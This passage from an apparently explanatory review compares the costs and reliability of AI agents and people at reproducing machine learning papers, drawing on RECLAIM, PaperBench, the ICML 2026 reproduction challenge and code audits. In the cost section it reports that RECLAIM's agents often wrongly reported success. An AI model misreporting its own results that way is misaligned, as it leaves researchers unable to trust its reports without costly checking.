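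In another session, the R code crashed because it used up a section of memory called the C stack. The agent eventually suggested switching to the older version of R named in the README, which worked. The person noted that following the README from the start would have saved more than half an hour.

#### Limits of the trial

The five people who reproduced the results also co-wrote the study. They knew when they were using an agent and may have hoped it would help. The researchers published the session logs partly so that others could look for signs of this bias. A sample of five is also too small to show whether the agent helps some people or fields more than others.

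The researchers did not know what each paper's code should produce on their machines. They could only compare a result with the published number, so they could not tell whether a mismatch came from the session or from the paper.

The papers were probably easier to reproduce than average, since award-winning papers may have better code and the team excluded long experiments. Every paper also had released code, so the trial measured the time saved on rerunning existing code. Reimplementing a method leaves many more decisions to the agent, and the agent most often needed a person's help with decisions about the experiment.

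A person who reproduces a paper by hand also learns how its code and data work. The trial did not measure this benefit, which matters to researchers who want to build on the method.

### What a reproduction costs

RECLAIM gives the clearest figures for the cost of an agent. Its 396 runs cost $4,835 in total, of which 73 were confirmed reproductions:

$4,835 / 396 ≈ $12.21 per run

$4,835 / 73 ≈ $66 per confirmed reproduction

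The $66 includes the cost of the failed runs. GPU time accounts for 78% of the total, at an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour. The language models cost less than $3 per run on average, partly because Salunkhe and colleagues left out the more expensive ones.

A reproduction probably costs more when there is no code. If a run cost the same regardless of what had been released, a confirmed reproduction would cost an average of about $54 with code, data and weights, and about $124 without code. These averages don't predict the cost of reproducing a particular paper, because an agent that misunderstands a method may do so on every run, and six runs at $12 each could all fail.

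PaperBench was much more expensive. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost $400 in model use, or $8,000 for one run on each of the 20 papers. Grading added $66 per attempt, coincidentally the same as RECLAIM's cost per reproduction. With three runs per paper, the full test would cost about $28,000, including grading. They estimate that the code-only variant would cost roughly half as much to run. Grading it would cost $10 per attempt.

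Equally accurate agents can also differ in cost. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort scored the same in Codex CLI, but Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The amount of text an agent processes doesn't reliably predict its cost, because model prices differ and some scaffolds save money by caching (reusing text the model has already processed), which CORE-Agent did not do.

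#### Comparing the cost with a person's time

Comparing these figures with the cost of human work requires assuming a wage. Starace and colleagues use $100 an hour for an expert when they estimate the cost of grading by hand. At that wage, $66 pays for about 40 minutes of an expert's work.

The hours that Gundersen and colleagues recorded give a rough idea of how long people need to reproduce a paper. They spent 176 hours on the seven papers with code and fully or partly reproduced six, which is about 29 hours per success. On the 15 papers without code, they spent 532 hours for five successes, or about 106 hours each. These totals are somewhat too high, because the team recorded the full 40 hours whenever they gave up on a paper they could not finish in the time left.

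The randomized trial gives a much lower figure for people working from released code. Its 25 manual sessions lasted at most three hours each and produced 15 matches, an average of at most five hours per match.

| Work | Basis | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM agents, all papers | Model use and GPU time | $66 |
| RECLAIM agents, no code | The same, assuming equal cost per run | About $124 |
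| People in the randomized trial, with code | At most 5 hours at $100 | At most $500 |
| People in the 22-paper study, with code | 29 hours at $100 | About $2,900 |
| People in the 22-paper study, no code | 106 hours at $100 | About $10,600 |

The agents are cheaper in every comparison, but how much cheaper depends on the human figure used. With code, the figure from the randomized trial puts the human cost per success at up to about nine times that of the agents, and the figure from the 22-paper study puts it at more than 50 times. The comparison with the trial is fairer because both sides had to recover a single result, whereas the goal in the 22-paper study was to cover as many of a paper's experiments as time allowed. Halving the wage would halve the human costs, but the agents would still be cheaper unless people in the trial needed far less time than the three-hour limit.

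The human figures exclude computing costs, which would widen the gap, and the agents' figures exclude the costs of the judge and any human checking, which would narrow it. Checking matters because RECLAIM's agents often wrongly reported success. If someone on $100 an hour spent 15 minutes checking each of the 396 runs, that would add $9,900 and raise the cost per confirmed reproduction from $66 to about $202. An hour of checking per run would raise it to about $609, more than a manual match cost in the trial. The saving therefore depends on a judge good enough to spare people most of the checking.

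### The missing comparison

No study reviewed here has tested current frontier agents and skilled people on the same machine learning papers without code. PaperBench's human trial used such papers, but its agent is two years old. The randomized trial used a much newer agent but gave everyone the authors' code. RECLAIM has 33 papers without code, but no people attempted them, and its agents did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini. The expert solutions in PaperBenchX cannot be used to estimate a human success rate, because the testers kept only tasks that an expert had completed.

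RECLAIM's best rate of 15% on papers without code is hard to interpret without this comparison. If skilled people could reproduce 60% of those papers in the same way, the agents would be far behind, but if people managed only 20%, most of the difficulty would lie in the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people reproduce the papers, partly because it would take so much effort. The 22-paper study recorded 35 hours per paper without code. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 33 papers would take nearly 1,200 hours and cost almost $120,000 at $100 an hour. The total might be lower because each RECLAIM target is a single experiment.

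A useful trial would give people and agents the same targets, GPU budgets and judge, and would record active human work separately from time spent waiting for experiments. It would also need to test people working with agents, since many researchers would use agents that way. Each group would need to make several attempts per paper, to avoid comparing the best human attempt with an agent's average.

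## Reproducing a whole conference with agents

From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, ran ICML 2026 Open Reproductions. Its 1,221 participants and their agents published 6,816 attempts to reproduce 2,226 of the conference's papers. That is 17 times as many attempts as in RECLAIM, but the participants chose their own papers and agents, which makes the results much harder to interpret.

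### How the challenge worked

A participant picked a paper and handed it to an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The agent published its work as a logbook, a small website with one page per claim. Logging software saved each command the agent ran through it, with its output and running time. Hugging Face's guide for agents also required a summary comparing the attempt's size and cost with those of a full replication. The agent had to attempt the reproduction even if the paper had no public code.

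The guide told agents to test their programs on a small scale and then, wherever feasible, run at least one larger experiment for each claim. An agent could use a toy experiment, such as one on a small part of the data or with a far weaker model, only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible. The agent then had to label the experiment as a toy and explain what had prevented the real one.

A judge, the language model GLM-5.2, then read the logbook and gave each claim a verdict. Hugging Face (2026) set the points as follows.

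| Verdict on a claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Verified (full reproduction) | 2 |
| Falsified (full falsification) | 2 |
| Toy (reproduced only at toy scale) | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Participants competed on total points, and each could count only one logbook per paper. The prizes were $4,000 in GPU credits, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result. The organizers planned to read the top logbooks themselves before naming winners.

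Participants earned as much for falsifying a claim as for reproducing it, so they had no reason to favor the paper. But they also earned as much for a claim that an agent could check in minutes on a laptop as for one that needed days of training.

An agent could also replace a commercial language model with a comparable open one and still get full points, provided the model was not the paper's own contribution. A different model can't be expected to produce the same numbers, so for some "verified" claims the agent found a similar effect without matching the published value, which RECLAIM would not accept.

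### What the judge found

Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face published the results in August in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The percentages and the counts of 266 and 242 in this table come from Abid, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | About 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
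| At least one falsified or contested claim | About 512 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different participants | 242 | 11% |

A paper can be in several of these groups. At least 26% of the papers had no claim that was verified, falsified or contested, often because artifacts were missing or the agent had run only a small test.

One verified claim is a low bar for a paper with several. The challenge covered 35,908 claims, or about five per logbook. Suppose every paper had exactly five claims, and that the 12% of papers that were fully reproduced had all five verified. The other 39% with a verified claim would have between one and four. The share of all claims with a verification would then be at least

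12% + 39% × 1/5 ≈ 20%

and at most

12% + 39% × 4/5 ≈ 43%.

So the 51% is compatible with agents having verified only a fifth of the claims.

Repeated attempts also raise the figures. The average paper had three logbooks, and each additional one is another chance to verify or falsify something but can't remove the paper from either group.

### Two participants with 715 logbooks

A user called ProCreations posted about coming second, and a commenter replied with a recount of the leaderboard from the challenge's public files.

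| Participant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 of 3,882 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 of 3,884 |

These two filed over a tenth of all the logbooks. ai-sherpa averaged 19 a day, which leaves little time for a person to read the papers, let alone check what the agent did with them.

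Both got at least 98% of the points available to them, while the best agent in RECLAIM reproduced 27% of its targets. Falsifications explain only a little of this gap, since 91% of ai-sherpa's claims were verified. Better models may explain some of it, but the choice of papers probably matters more. Tang, another participant, lists several reproductions that needed only an ordinary processor, including numerical checks of theoretical results, and five benchmark papers that involved running models but not training any. These are legitimate reproductions, but they avoid the long training runs on which agents in RECLAIM did worst.

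Participants also had little computing power. Hugging Face offered $20 in GPU credit to the first 750 people who asked, which buys ten H100-hours at RECLAIM's price. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) records that the credits ran out on July 17, two days into the challenge, so at least 471 participants got no credit.

The rules also seem to have let participants improve their verdicts, which became final only at the deadline. Until then, participants could update their logbooks. If the judge called a claim inconclusive, a participant could have the agent add evidence until the judge was satisfied. This is a sensible way to get better logbooks, but it makes the final verdicts a poor measure of how often an agent succeeds on its first attempt.

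The percentages therefore describe the papers that participants picked, not ICML as a whole. Choosing easy papers probably raised the 51%. Whether the 23% is too high or too low is less clear, because some participants may have looked for weak claims to falsify, and agents' mistakes could also produce falsifications.

### Weak logbooks and a disputed corollary

The experiments in some logbooks had little to do with the paper. AgentSelect is a benchmark for recommending a suitable AI agent to someone who describes a task in ordinary language. To test it, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, and the model solved four. This doesn't show whether AgentSelect recommends good agents, yet the logbook included an estimate that it would earn five toy-scale points. In another logbook built on the same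 template, JIghomena used ten MATH-500 problems to test a paper on how language models process very long texts.

Toy logbooks like these increase the number of attempts, and perhaps the number of papers examined. They can't increase the number of papers with a verified claim unless the judge mistakes them for full reproductions, so if anything they lower the 51% figure.

The cases where two serious attempts disagreed are more interesting. The commenter found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that were marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another, even though the claim was worded identically in both. Of ProCreations's 267 falsifications, 142 conflicted with a verification in another logbook.

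Two participants received opposite verdicts on Corollary 5.6 in a paper on balancing the learning rates of a network's layers. The corollary covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the balanced point was a local maximum, contrary to the corollary. The judge marked the claim as falsified. AceVikings's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths and found results that agreed with the corollary. It also tested 0.66, where the result did not agree, but attributed this to slow convergence. The judge marked the claim as verified.

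Both results could be correct, since a statement can hold for small values of α and fail at the limit. But the corollary includes the limit, so if it fails there, it is false as written. ProCreations's experiment was the better test because it tested the value where the claim was most likely to fail. The miss at 0.66 should have led the other agent to test the limit too.

The judge graded each logbook on the evidence inside it, as its instructions required, and did not reconcile the two. Each verdict in this challenge therefore applies to one logbook. To get a verdict on the paper, someone has to read all the logbooks on it and decide which experiment tested the claim properly.

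### Errors that people confirmed

Abid describes four problems that held up after review.

One was a flawed theorem about robustness, meaning how well a method withstands disturbances. Agents are well suited to testing such theorems because a program can try thousands of cases, and a single case that meets the theorem's conditions but contradicts its conclusion refutes it. Cases that agree with the theorem don't prove it, however many there are, so a "verified" verdict on a theoretical claim is weaker than a falsified one, provided the agent understood the conditions correctly.

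In a second case, short experiments missed the counterexamples, which appeared only late in a run. An agent that stopped early would have reported that the claim held. This is a serious weakness in a challenge where most participants had very little computing power, and some of the verified claims may be wrong for the same reason.

The third problem was a mismatch between the loss function in a paper's theory and the one in its code. The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A proof about one loss may not apply to a model trained with another. Rerunning the code can reproduce the published numbers without revealing the mismatch, so the agent has to compare the code with the mathematics.

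The fourth involved padding tokens, the filler that programs add to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. An evaluation should ignore them, but here they distorted the result. This can happen when a program averages a score over every token, including the padding.

When the organizers contacted authors about findings like these, several authors confirmed them and began making corrections.

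Other falsifications turned out to be the agent's mistake. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one that the organizers withdrew because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. If one program takes 200 milliseconds and another takes 3 seconds, an agent that compares 200 with 3 will conclude that the first is slower. The commands and outputs in such a logbook can all be genuine, so tracing the numbers to a run would not catch the mistake.

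Abid argues that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long-run behavior and judge results that aren't numerical. The 242 papers with conflicting results also suggest that people are needed. If all of them belong to the 23% with a falsified or contested claim, at least two participants disagreed about nearly half of the papers in that group. Treating a falsified verdict as more than a reason to check the claim again would be unfair to an author.

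### An audit that did not let people choose

In July, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran its own agent on papers from the same conference. SAI used all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks from 23,918 submissions. This avoids the problem of participants picking easy papers, though the best-rated papers are not typical either.

机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: we don't read papers anymore", 2026) reports that 104 of the 168 papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agent reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. The article counts these papers out of the 105 reproductions, which gives shares of 32% and 8%. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) counts them out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, which gives 37% and 9%.

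程 also writes that the other 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced. This is too strong, because the 58 would include a paper in which the agent reproduced 35% of the claims. Many of the failures also resulted from SAI's own limits. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, or 42% to 50% excluding the experiments that SAI did not run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for.

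SAI estimated that a complete rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper at Google Cloud's list prices. For 17 papers it would cost over $100,000, and for one almost $2.2 million. Volunteers with $20 of credit could not have rerun most of these papers in full. Another four papers relied on models their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

The audit also found specific contradictions. One paper promoted its method mainly for training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script to compute the scores. Anyone can confirm these findings by opening the files, so they are much firmer than a low reproduction score.

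### Finding errors by reading the code

Agents can audit a paper far more cheaply if they don't have to repeat its experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, an agent that compares a paper's claims with its repository. A second pass then tries to refute each finding before a person sees it. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, so here too nobody could favor easy papers.

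AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between the paper's description and its code. It found the code behind every traced result in only 8% of papers. For about half of the findings, the agent wrote a small program to demonstrate the problem.

Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 findings from 30 of the papers. They judged two to be incorrect and another ten to be trivial. These findings were much more reliable than the ICML falsifications, probably because "this script is missing" is a simpler statement than "this claim is false". The check doesn't show how many problems AuditOwl missed, and the models in SciCoQA missed more than half of the known problems in that study.

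Language models can find many errors from a paper's text alone. 程 describes a checker based on GPT-5 that flagged an average of 4.7 objective errors per paper in published AI research, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Over half were in mathematics or formulas. Most of the errors were minor, but the checker found some that might affect how to read the results in 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, though this could be because papers or appendices got longer, not because authors became less careful.

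### Asking the authors

The ICML challenge contacted authors after it had results, but STAI-X 2026, a small machine learning conference, involved them from the start. Dong and colleagues had an agent audit all 36 accepted papers before publication, and the conference would not publish a paper with unresolved issues.

Authors filled in a checklist with a row for each experimental table or figure. In each row, they gave the script and command that produced the result, the expected output and running time, and how much a repeat run might differ. They declared whether the released material could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. One agent then spent up to 30 minutes checking each result, and a second agent reviewed its findings and decided whether the authors needed to do anything. Human reviewers approved every request to authors before it was sent.

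The agents examined 133 results. The code produced fresh output for 48 of them but not for the other 85. The agents asked for action on only 17 of those 85. For the other 68, the authors had typically declared the obstacle, such as private data, or the experiment was too large for the time limit. The agents also asked for action on three of the 48 results whose code had run.

After human review, ten papers received 20 requests about missing code, crashes and mismatches with the paper. The authors replied with fixes or explanations, and a second round of checks recommended closing 15 of the requests. Reviewers eventually closed all 20. For some results, the authors had clarified what their code was supposed to do, but full reproduction remained untested.

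To see how much the checklist mattered, Dong and colleagues repeated the first audit on the same 39 results from those ten papers, three times with the checklist complete and three times with it blank.

| Repeat | Results needing action, complete checklist | Results needing action, blank checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 |

The checklist reduced the number of requests every time. This is an improvement only if the dropped requests were unnecessary, which the experiment does not show. An author could also use a checklist to explain away a real fault. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test of an AI assistant for NeurIPS checklists, in which rewriting the explanations improved the evaluations of unchanged papers. The STAI-X agent is partly protected against this because it reads and runs the code.

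The count ranged from 21 to 25 even with the same papers and checklist. Hans and Bilionis got steadier outcomes on a smaller scale, using a workflow that makes an agent save its progress and check its evidence against the claim. Across 12 runs on four scientific machine learning papers, their agents matched all 158 targets they had recorded, but a claim that a run left off its list could not count against it.

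MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, also combined agent checks with replies from authors. For some papers, the agent read training logs that the authors supplied instead of repeating the training. This saves a lot of computing, but the check is reliable only if the logs are genuine.

### Agents in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which began in 2018 and is now an official NeurIPS track, checks papers much more slowly. The NeurIPS call sets no separate rules for work done by agents. Every study must first pass peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the organizers then briefly check that it suits the track.

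A logbook from the ICML challenge would need much more work to get through this process. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the organizers want authors to test specific claims in depth, extend them to new settings and explain what they found, and they value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation. They also reject the idea that a paper is simply reproducible or not, which is roughly the view a leaderboard of verdicts encourages.

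MLRC (2026) accepted 16 studies for presentation in Sydney on December 10. Most examine a single paper or method in detail, and in two cases, a pair of studies examines the same original work. The Best Paper Award went to Iversen and colleagues for AuditOwl.
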